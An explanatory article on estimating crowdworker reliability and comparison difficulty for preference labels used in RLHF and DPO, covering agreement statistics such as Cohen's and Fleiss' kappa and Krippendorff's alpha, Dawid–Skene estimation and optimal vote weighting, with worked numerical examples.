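# Weighting crowdworker preference labels by rater reliability and item difficulty

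## Why not count every preference label equally?

Companies that build AI models use preference labels to train a model towards the answers people like and to rank finished models by whose answers people like better. To produce a label, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, together called a comparison, and records which response is better. Raters are often crowdworkers whom the company finds through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Upwork. Raters differ in care and knowledge, and some comparisons are much harder than others, yet the standard methods count every label equally. The alternative is to estimate, mostly from the labels themselves, how reliable each rater is and how difficult each comparison is, and to weight the labels accordingly.

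### From the rater's screen to the training loss

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters chat with language models at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the rater saw two possible responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The rater could also mark how strong the preference was. The team left out comparisons with the weakest mark but otherwise ignored these marks, treating the remaining comparisons as "binary and of equal weight".

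A rater asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, gets a two-line answer and a two-page answer, and picks the short one. The training code receives the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$, but not the rater's name, how long she took or whether she hesitated.

To learn from such a record one needs a model of how choices arise from quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between the scores, the quality gap:

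$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When the gap is 0, raters are equally likely to choose either response. They choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

A reward model is a neural network that outputs such a score for any prompt and response. Developers fit it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the following loss over $N$ labels. The usual formula has no $w_i$. Writing it in makes the assumption visible:

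$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad w_i=1 \text{ for every label}$$

The derivative of one term with respect to its quality gap has magnitude $w_i$ times the probability that the reward model currently gives to the choice opposite the label. With $w_i=1$, this magnitude depends only on how improbable the label is under the model. If the model already scores a comparison correctly with a gap of 3, a correct label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.05, while an accidental wrong label produces one of 0.95.

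In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They start from the same goal, a high reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best language model for that goal has a known form: its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

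$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained. The "per-example importance weight" that Rafailov and colleagues describe in the gradient is the same pull as before. It grows with the error of the language model's implicit reward, regardless of who gave the label.

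A rater's reliability is the probability that her label matches the preference that the model assumes to be correct. There are two places to put such a quantity. One can multiply the loss by it, as with $w_i$ above, so that a weight of 0 deletes the label. Or one can put it inside the logarithm, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do. They give each comparison an unknown reliability $q$, the probability that the label transmits the true preference and not its opposite. If $\Delta$ is the quality gap in favour of the chosen response, then

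$$P(\text{the label as recorded})=q\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Ordinary DPO sets $q=1$ for every comparison. At $q=\tfrac12$, the probability is one half regardless of the gap, so the label has no effect on training. At $q=0$, the label counts as a preference for the other response.

When several raters label the same comparison, counting them equally can mean training on every label or only on the majority vote. Suppose three of five raters choose the short answer about rice. If all five labels enter the loss, and the two scores can move freely, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41, where the predicted chance that a rater prefers the short answer is 60%, matching the vote share. Many pipelines take a majority vote first, which discards the split. As Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a 3-to-2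 vote then trains the model exactly as a 5-to-0 vote does. Training on every label may not preserve the disagreement in practice either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models both ways and found that even those trained on every label predicted similar gaps for disputed comparisons and for comparisons where raters agreed.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known loss that weights comparisons unequally, for reasons unrelated to the rater. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the team asked raters to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the team shuffled these overlapping comparisons in as separate data points, the reward model overfit, so they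 averaged the loss over each ranking.

### Four reasons why two raters differ

Opposite labels on the same comparison look identical in the data whatever produced them. The causes are quite different.

Some labels are wrong because the rater was careless or lacked skill. Suppose a prompt asks for 68 degrees Fahrenheit in Celsius, and one response gives 20 degrees and the other 36. A rater might pick 36 because she clicked without reading or isn't familiar with Celsius. Most people would find the right answer, 20. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes lapses of attention, mistakes and unclear guidelines as noise, although unclear guidelines are hardly the rater's fault. Researchers can reduce this noise by fixing the errors or improving the task.

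Two careful, competent raters can also disagree because the responses are almost equally good. If two summaries of a news story differ by one synonym, for example, each rater chooses almost at random. Such comparisons are common in training data, since developers often draw both responses from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, "especially for pairs of similar outputs". Better models may make this problem worse, since Bai and colleagues note that two high-quality responses tend to have similar scores and are therefore harder to tell apart.

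Sometimes the quality gap is large but difficult to see. Suppose two responses explain how to appeal a parking fine, and one relies on a regulation that does not exist. A rater who looks up the regulation will reject that response, but one who judges by tone and detail may well prefer it. Anthropic instructed its raters to distrust web links because the model invented them, yet raters still often preferred responses with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, but they called these links probably among the simplest possible "lies" to debunk.

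Finally, raters may want different things. For example, a user asks for help declining a wedding invitation, and one response drafts a polite but untrue excuse while the other drafts an honest refusal. Two raters may read both carefully and understand them, yet choose differently because they disagree about white lies. A single rater can face a similar conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for help with murder, where the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. Its raters therefore ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they did not have to settle the trade-off in a single label.

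It is hard to establish how often each cause produces disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed comparisons from two datasets and traced over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Their list of causes has no category for inattentive raters; its "errors" category covers errors in the responses, which raters notice or weigh differently. The method probably undercounts carelessness, because someone who reads two responses afterwards can nearly always find a difference in style that would explain a split. The finding is still good evidence that carelessness does not explain all disagreement.

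A reliability weight should correct the temperature case but little else. The near-identical summaries need no correction, because a gap of zero already predicts an even split, and marking raters down for such comparisons would penalize them for a task at which nobody could do better. For the parking fine, a weight can help if it depends on the subject, since a rater who knows traffic law deserves more weight there than one who does not. But if all the raters believe the invented regulation, their agreement makes each of them appear reliable, and no calculation from the labels alone will reveal the mistake. For the wedding invitation, a low weight would only replace one group's standard with another's.

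A 3-to-2 vote on a single comparison fits at least three explanations equally well, because one response would get 60% of the votes under each. The quality gap could be overwhelming and the raters' reliability 0.6, the raters could be flawless and the gap only 0.41, or the raters could be flawless and the gap overwhelming, with three fifths of them holding one view of white lies and two fifths the other. Telling these apart requires knowing how the same raters labelled other comparisons, or having information from outside the labels.

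### Two early choices: screen the raters or trust the crowd

The two RLHF papers of 2022 handled the problem before any loss came into play, and in nearly opposite ways.

Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly for their agreement with the researchers, then counted every rater's rankings equally. They measured how closely candidates matched them in flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and scored candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers then chose about 40 contractors subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7. It is unclear how much the screening helped, because a second group of raters from the same vendors, hired without screening, agreed with one another at least as often as the screened group did.

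Bai and colleagues identified their roughly 20 most prolific raters, who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them by the sophistication and variety of their conversations rather than by any measure of agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and they banned a few raters whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking, though their crowd was rather small for this. Each comparison also had only one vote, from the rater who held the conversation, so errors could average out only across different comparisons, in the reward model.

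They did try to measure rater quality by having raters review one another's conversations. But raters who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the responses they compared were harder to choose between. As in the 3-to-2 example, a low score could reflect hard comparisons rather than an unreliable rater. This is the main reason to estimate reliability and difficulty together. The team dropped the attempt and remarked that it had got its results without sophisticated quality controls.

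That remark is the best argument for equal counting, but it shows only that the method worked, and weighting might still have improved on it. Comparing the two papers can't settle the question because they differ in their models, prompts and tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, provides more direct evidence. It reports that leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not help.

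The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the two teams also wanted different things from their raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, so raters were applying the researchers' judgement to cases the researchers had no time for. On that view, a rater who disagrees with the researchers is wrong, and it makes sense to test raters for agreement with them. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating the labels as independent evidence. If the evidence concerns facts, agreement among raters is still a sensible check, but if it concerns what people prefer, there is no reason to expect agreement. Rater reliability can therefore be measured only after someone has decided what the labels should match.

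### What to do with an estimate

Someone who has estimated rater reliability or comparison difficulty can use the estimates to drop labels, weight them, or buy more.

Dropping unreliable raters is the crudest method. It guards against raters who click at random, but it also discards the information supplied by a rater who is right 65% of the time, which weighting keeps. *RE-PO* (2025), for instance, fits one reliability parameter for each of the 227 raters in a public dataset and uses these parameters in training. Huang and colleagues combine dropping and weighting. They discard comparisons whose most probable true preference is a tie, and weight the rest by how strongly the reliable raters agree. The weakness of weighting is that the weights are themselves estimates. Even if all the right answers were known, ten labels from a rater who is right 70% of the time would give an estimate of her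 reliability with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

Buying more labels for each comparison avoids much of this problem but costs more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. For each comparison labelled three times, the same budget would have paid for single labels on two more comparisons. Estimating difficulty helps identify which comparisons are worth labelling again.

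The benefit of weighting labels depends on whether they are used to rank models or to train them. Ranking gives scores to candidates, such as competing language models, using many votes on each pair. Bai and colleagues converted their raters' votes into Elo scores, the scale used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of quality gap equal to about 174 Elo points. Purely random errors do limited damage to a ranking. If a model would win 75% of its votes without errors and a fifth of all labels are randomly flipped, it wins 65%. Its lead shrinks from about 191 Elo points to 108, but it stays ahead. Errors are more likely to change the order when they favour one candidate, or when the poor raters vote mostly on certain pairs.

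In training data, nearly every comparison is new and often has a single label, so there are no other votes to average. Luo and colleagues show that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, then even when one knows the true quality gap $\Delta$ exactly, the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, which is 12% at a gap of 2 and 50% at a gap of zero. With one label per comparison, one can therefore learn a good deal about a rater who has labelled hundreds of comparisons, but very little about any single comparison.

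## What do agreement statistics say about preference labels?

When several raters label the same comparison, the simplest way to check the labels is to count how often the raters agree. Papers that release preference labels often report a single agreement number. That number depends on how reliable the raters are, but also on how hard the comparisons are, how the calculation treats ties, and whether the raters share a bias.

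### Four ways to count agreement

Percent agreement, $A_o$, is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same response. Some of it is luck, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce, $A_e$, and divide by the largest possible margin above chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative below that. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, calculates $A_e$ from each rater's own habits. If the two raters pick the first response with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

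$$A_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose two raters label 200 comparisons, each picks the first response half the time, and they agree on 140, or 70%. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is $(0.70-0.50)/0.50=0.40$.

Now suppose the two raters agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%, but each picks the first response 90% of the time. Chance agreement is $0.81+0.01=0.82$, and kappa is only $(0.85-0.82)/0.18\approx0.17$. Both raters usually pick the first response, but they mostly disagree about when the second is better. Each picked the second response 20 times, and they did so together only 5 times. Artstein and Poesio (2008) give a more extreme example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, in which 95% of the material belongs to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

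Randomizing the order of the responses prevents most such cases. The better response then comes first about half the time, so raters who judge by quality pick the first response about half the time. That makes $A_e$ close to 0.5 and kappa close to $2A_o-1$. Even if both raters pick the first response 60% of the time, $A_e$ rises only to 0.52. With two options and a random order, kappa therefore adds little to percent agreement, except when the raters favour a position. Two raters who click the first response 90% of the time without reading will agree on 82% of comparisons, but their kappa will be 0.

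Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. If $n$ raters label comparison $i$, and $n_{i1}$ of them choose the first response and $n_{i2}$ the second, the agreement on that comparison is the share of rater pairs who match:

$$A_i=\frac{n_{i1}(n_{i1}-1)+n_{i2}(n_{i2}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In a 3-to-2 vote, 4 of the 10 pairs of raters agree, so $A_i=0.4$. $A_o$ is the average of $A_i$ over all comparisons. To calculate $A_e$, Fleiss pools everyone's labels. If a share $\bar p$ of them favours the first response, then $A_e=\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$. Every comparison must have the same number of raters, though they can be different people.

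Krippendorff's alpha drops that restriction and also handles graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". It compares the disagreement within comparisons, $D_o$, with the disagreement between labels from anywhere in the dataset, $D_e$. In the notation of Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, slightly simplified,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad D_o=\frac1n\sum_u\frac{1}{m_u-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\delta^2(c_{iu},c_{ju}),\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\delta^2(c_a,c_b)$$

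Here $c_{iu}$ is rater $i$'s label on comparison $u$, $m_u$ is the number of labels on that comparison, and $n$ is the total number of labels on comparisons with at least two labels. The last sum runs over all pairs of those $n$ labels. For plain choices, $\delta^2$ is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ, which makes alpha nearly equal to Fleiss' kappa in large datasets. For grades on a numerical scale, $\delta^2$ is the squared difference between the two grades.

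Krippendorff works through a table of four raters and twelve items with 7 of the 48 labels missing. One more label is excluded because it is the only one on its item. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements in the table are between nearby values, and the distance measures for ranks and numbers count these as smaller disagreements.

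| Statistic | More than two raters | Missing labels | Graded preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Yes, as an average over pairs | Yes, using the pairs that exist | No |
| Cohen's kappa | No, in its original form | Uses only comparisons that both raters labelled | Only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes | No, every comparison needs the same number of labels | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |

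Agreement coefficients can't be calculated when every comparison has only one label. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares expert raters with crowdworkers, had to leave out the public dataset PRISM because each of its conversations has one participant, so no two raters judge the same responses.

### What the published figures compare

*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) reports that researchers in computational linguistics commonly accept an agreement coefficient above 0.8 as reliable. With two options in random order, a coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to 90% agreement, which preference labels rarely come near.

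MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets with several labels per comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 raters labelled 10,461 comparisons, and each comparison has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5. In its successor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters compare two responses directly on a scale from −3 to 3. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when a preference the user expressed earlier should affect its answer. Its two raters marked every reply they found acceptable, so its agreement figure does not measure agreement on an ordinary choice between two responses.

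| Dataset | Raters compared | Treatment of ties | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with one another | No rule given with the figure | 72.6% ± 1.5 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with one another | No rule given with the figure | 77.3% ± 1.3 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Researchers with crowdworkers | No rule given with the figure | About 63% | Bai and colleagues |
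| MultiPref | Two experts | A tie is a possible answer | 49.9% | *Whose Gold?* |
| MultiPref | All four raters | A tie is a possible answer | Weighted κ 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, before filtering | Three to five raters | Equal scores make a tie | Weighted κ 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | Three to five raters | No tie option | Weighted κ 0.489 | Wang and colleagues |
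| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | The three most similar labels | Excludes comparisons whose average rounds to 0 | Weighted κ 0.878 | Wang and colleagues |
| PairPref | Two raters | Raters mark all acceptable replies | 62.0% exact match | *PairPref* |

One can't rank these datasets by quality from the table, because the treatment of ties alone can change a figure by 20 points. Suppose two raters label 100 comparisons. They choose the same response on 45, both declare a tie on 10, and choose opposite responses on 15. On the other 30, one declares a tie and the other chooses a response. If a tie counts as a third answer, they agree 55% of the time. If the researchers drop every comparison with a tie, they agree on 45 of 60, or 75%. A quarter of the labels in this example are ties, which is close to the 26% that *ResponseRank* counts in a copy of MultiPref from which it removed very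 long texts. The low figure for MultiPref's experts therefore doesn't mean that they preferred opposite responses half the time. *Whose Gold?* avoids breaking ties by keeping only comparisons on which both experts agree and both crowdworkers agree.

The weighted kappas penalize each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, which makes sense for strength of preference but obscures whether raters agree on which response won. On Wang and colleagues' scale, which has no zero, −1 and 1 are two points apart, and so are 1 and 3. Two raters who slightly prefer opposite responses therefore count as disagreeing just as much as two who prefer the same response with different strength. Some of the disagreement in these figures may come from people who agree on the winner but use the scale differently.

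Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 in HelpSteer2-Preference because Wang and colleagues removed disagreement. They kept the three most similar labels on each comparison and discarded the 10% of comparisons where even those three differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the comparisons whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, which raised it to 0.878. Kappa would rise under this procedure even if every rater had answered at random, because it selects labels that resemble each other. The rise therefore does not by itself show that removing outliers works, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. Only the 0.489 measures how well the raters agreed, although the filtered labels may well be better for training.

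Agreement depends on the question as much as on the raters. The two raters in *PairPref* agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a preference applied to a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. When they marked the acceptable replies for the same situations, they chose exactly the same set 62.0% of the time. Matching a whole set is a stricter test than matching on a yes or no, and the lower figure doesn't suggest that the raters were careless.

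### Same agreement, different causes

Even when two datasets use the same rules, an average can't distinguish poor raters from hard comparisons. Suppose four raters label seven comparisons, with F for a preference for the first response and S for the second. In the first dataset, Dan is clicking more or less at random:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | F | S | F | S | F | S | F |
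| Ben | F | S | F | S | F | S | F |
| Cleo | F | S | F | S | F | S | F |
| Dan | S | S | F | F | S | S | S |

In the second, all four raters are equally good, but the last three comparisons are too close to call:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | F | S | F | S | F | S | F |
| Ben | F | S | F | S | F | F | S |
| Cleo | F | S | F | S | S | S | S |
| Dan | F | S | F | S | S | F | F |

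In the first dataset, Ana, Ben and Cleo always agree, and Dan matches each of them on 3 of 7 comparisons. In the second, every pair of raters agrees on 5 of 7. Average agreement over the six pairs is 71% in both datasets, close to the figure for InstructGPT's screened raters. Each dataset has 14 labels of each kind, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.43 in both and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.45 in both. However, ignoring Dan could fix the first dataset, while no rater stands out as the one to ignore in the second.

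The InstructGPT figures have the same ambiguity. If the two groups labelled different comparisons, the unscreened raters may have agreed more often because their comparisons were easier.

Artstein recommends breaking average agreement down by rater and by type of material. In the example for raters, five people judged whether computer-generated sentences matched their intended meaning, and their alpha was 0.708. Alpha for pairs of raters ranged from 0.593 to 0.801, and leaving out rater E raised the group's alpha to 0.740. Artstein adds that E differed from the others but was not necessarily worse.

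In his other example, which concerns difficulty, four people rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097, barely above chance, for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters could tell that evasive replies were mostly less coherent than direct ones, which was enough to make the overall alpha high, but they could not reliably tell evasive replies apart from each other. A preference dataset that mixes lopsided comparisons with close ones could have the same problem, with decent percent agreement overall but nearly random labels on the close comparisons.

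### When raters are wrong together

High agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing, which may not be quality. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, but each rater independently picks the longer response 90% of the time. Any two raters then agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of comparisons. If the response order is randomized, kappa is 0.64, which is higher than most of the figures above. But the raters pick the better response only half the time, and hiring more of them would only make the majority more likely to choose the longer response.

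Real raters differ in how much they favour length. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found preference labels lean towards longer responses. But in the disputed comparisons they examined, differences over length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. A preference for length can therefore lead raters to agree on some comparisons and disagree on others.

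Testing a reward model on new raters may not expose a shared bias either. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the labels of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The raters clearly had a lot in common, but the result would look the same if they shared a bias toward long answers.

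Detecting a bias that all raters share requires information from outside the group. Artstein describes an experiment in which people read phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the doctor who wrote the phrase thought the condition was. People with medical training consistently gave higher likelihoods than people without it. Doctors write these records for other doctors, so the trained readers were probably closer to what the writer meant. If the experimenters had recruited only lay people, no agreement coefficient could have shown that the whole group was underestimating the likelihoods. The readers estimated likelihoods rather than choosing between responses, but the problem is the same as with the invented parking regulation.

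Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference may share a bias toward the second response, which they preferred in 41.6% of comparisons, compared with 36.5% for the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour whichever response they read last. Raters also scored the helpfulness of each response separately, and the second scored higher in 39.3% of comparisons and the first in 33.9%. That fits the first explanation a little better, although the same raters read both responses before choosing, so the order could have affected both measures. Showing each pair in both orders to different raters would distinguish between the two explanations.

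If raters agree because they share a habit of picking the second response, kappa corrects for some of that agreement, since the habit raises the expected chance agreement $A_e$. Kappa doesn't correct for a shared preference for longer responses when the order is random, because the longer response comes first about half the time and $A_e$ stays near 0.5.

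## How can a rater's reliability be estimated without an answer key?

The agreement rate between two raters depends on the reliability of both. With three or more raters, one can often estimate each rater's reliability separately, because each is compared with several others and a reliable rater agrees more often with all of them.

### Working back from agreement

Suppose two raters have reliabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each errs equally often whichever response is better, and an error by one says nothing about whether the other will err. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

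$$a=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a product:

$$2a-1=4p_1p_2-2p_1-2p_2+1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The quantity $2p-1$ is a rater's margin over guessing. It is 0 for someone who flips coins and 1 for someone who is always right.

Two raters supply one equation with two unknowns. An agreement of 74% fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 0.98 and 0.75. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for this reason that three observers should assess the same patients, and gives an example with three radiologists. Suppose that raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only her own margin, squared:

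$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,\qquad (2p_2-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.24}{0.32}=0.36,\qquad (2p_3-1)^2=\frac{0.32\times0.24}{0.48}=0.16$$

The margins are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

However, the square root can also be negative. Raters with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, who usually choose the worse response, would agree with each other exactly as often as raters with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, choose the sign by assuming that the average reliability is above one half. Assuming instead that most raters beat chance usually gives the same answer. An exception is one rater at 0.95 and two at 0.4, who produce the same agreement rates as one at 0.05 and two at 0.6. The first group has an average above one half, but most raters beat chance only in the second.

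If all raters are equally reliable, a single agreement rate is enough to estimate their reliability. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters would then correspond to a reliability of about 0.84, although that figure averages over easy and hard comparisons.

These calculations can be far off when the agreement rates come from few comparisons. Suppose the three raters share 100 comparisons, and raters 2 and 3 agree on 57 instead of 62, a deviation of about one standard error. Rater 1's estimated reliability is then 1.02, which is impossible. The problem grows as the other raters get weaker, because the calculation divides by their agreement with each other. Bonald and Combes prove a guarantee for their own estimator that requires sixteen times as many comparisons when the margins of the most informative pair are halved.

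Raters in real datasets also label few of the same items. In MultiPref, two raters share fewer than three comparisons on average. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) offers one remedy. It sorts a rater's colleagues into pairs, estimates her error rate from the group of three she forms with each pair, and takes a weighted average of the estimates.

### The Dawid–Skene model

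Another approach is to guess the right answers, grade the raters against the guesses, and then use the grades to improve the guesses. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patient records. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix instead of a single reliability. For a choice between two responses, the matrix contains the probability that the rater picks the first response when it is better, and the probability that the rater picks it when the second is better. Unlike a single number, the matrix can therefore describe a rater who favours the first position.

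Let $C^{(j)}_{c,\ell}$ be the probability that rater $j$ gives label $\ell$ when the right answer is $c$, and let $\pi_c$ be the share of comparisons with right answer $c$. If $\ell_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label on comparison $i$, the E-step calculates how probable each answer is, given the current matrices:

$$T_i(c)=\frac{\pi_c\prod_j C^{(j)}_{c,\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{c',\ell_{ij}}}$$

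The M-step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and recalculates the shares and the matrices:

$$\pi_c=\frac1N\sum_i T_i(c),\qquad C^{(j)}_{c,\ell}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,\ell_{ij}=\ell}T_i(c)}{\sum_i T_i(c)}$$

The sums for rater $j$ include only the comparisons she labelled. The product in the E-step relies on the strong assumption that, given the right answer, the raters' errors are independent and nothing else about the comparison affects them. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption formally.

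Suppose four raters label eight comparisons, marking F if they prefer the first response and S if they prefer the second. The bottom row shows the starting point, which is the majority vote with the tie on comparison 8 split evenly.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | S |
| Jon | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | S |
| Kim | F | F | S | S | S | S | S | F |
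| Leo | F | F | F | F | F | F | S | F |
| Starting probability that F is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

We start with the M-step. The bottom row adds up to 3.5 comparisons on which F is right, which leaves 4.5 on which S is right. Leo chose F on all 3.5 comparisons where F is right and on 3.5 of the 4.5 where S is right, so he picks F with probability 1 when F is right and $3.5/4.5=0.78$ when S is right. For Kim, the two probabilities are $2.5/3.5=0.71$ and $0.5/4.5=0.11$. Ines and Jon each choose S with probability 1 when S is right and $0.5/3.5=0.14$ when F is right.

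The E-step now recalculates the probability for comparison 8, which was tied. The odds for S start at 9 to 7, based on the shares of right answers that are S and F. The S votes from Ines and Jon each multiply those odds by 7. Kim's F vote divides them by 6.4, but Leo's divides them by only 1.3 because he nearly always clicks F. The final odds are 7.6 to 1, so the probability that S is right rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

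A second round raises it to 0.994, which is far too confident for a 2-to-2 vote among raters with eight labels each. Ines and Jon disagree with the current guesses so rarely that the calculation treats them as almost infallible. Smoothing reduces this problem by adding imaginary labels to each matrix, so that a few real labels can't push a probability to 0 or 1. Dawid and Skene's abstract calls EM a "slow but sure" way to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the recorded labels most probable. Those estimates can still be poor when there is little data.

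### How much each vote should count

Once the reliabilities are known, the best way to combine votes follows from the same arithmetic. Assume again that raters err equally often in both directions, and that either response is equally likely to be better before anyone votes. A vote from a rater with reliability $p$ multiplies the odds for the response she chose by $p/(1-p)$. Independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add:

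$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first is better}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{second is better}\mid\text{votes})}=\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 for a vote for the first response and −1 for a vote for the second. Choosing the first response when the sum is positive and the second when it is negative minimizes the error rate, so $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is the optimal weight.

Suppose one rater with reliability 0.9 prefers the first response, and three raters with reliability 0.6 prefer the second. The first rater's vote has a weight of 2.20, and the other three have weights of 0.41 each, or 1.22 in total. The odds that the first response is better are $9/1.5^3=2.67$, which is a probability of 0.73. If five raters with reliability 0.6 preferred the second response, the first would still be slightly favored, but with six its probability would fall to 0.44.

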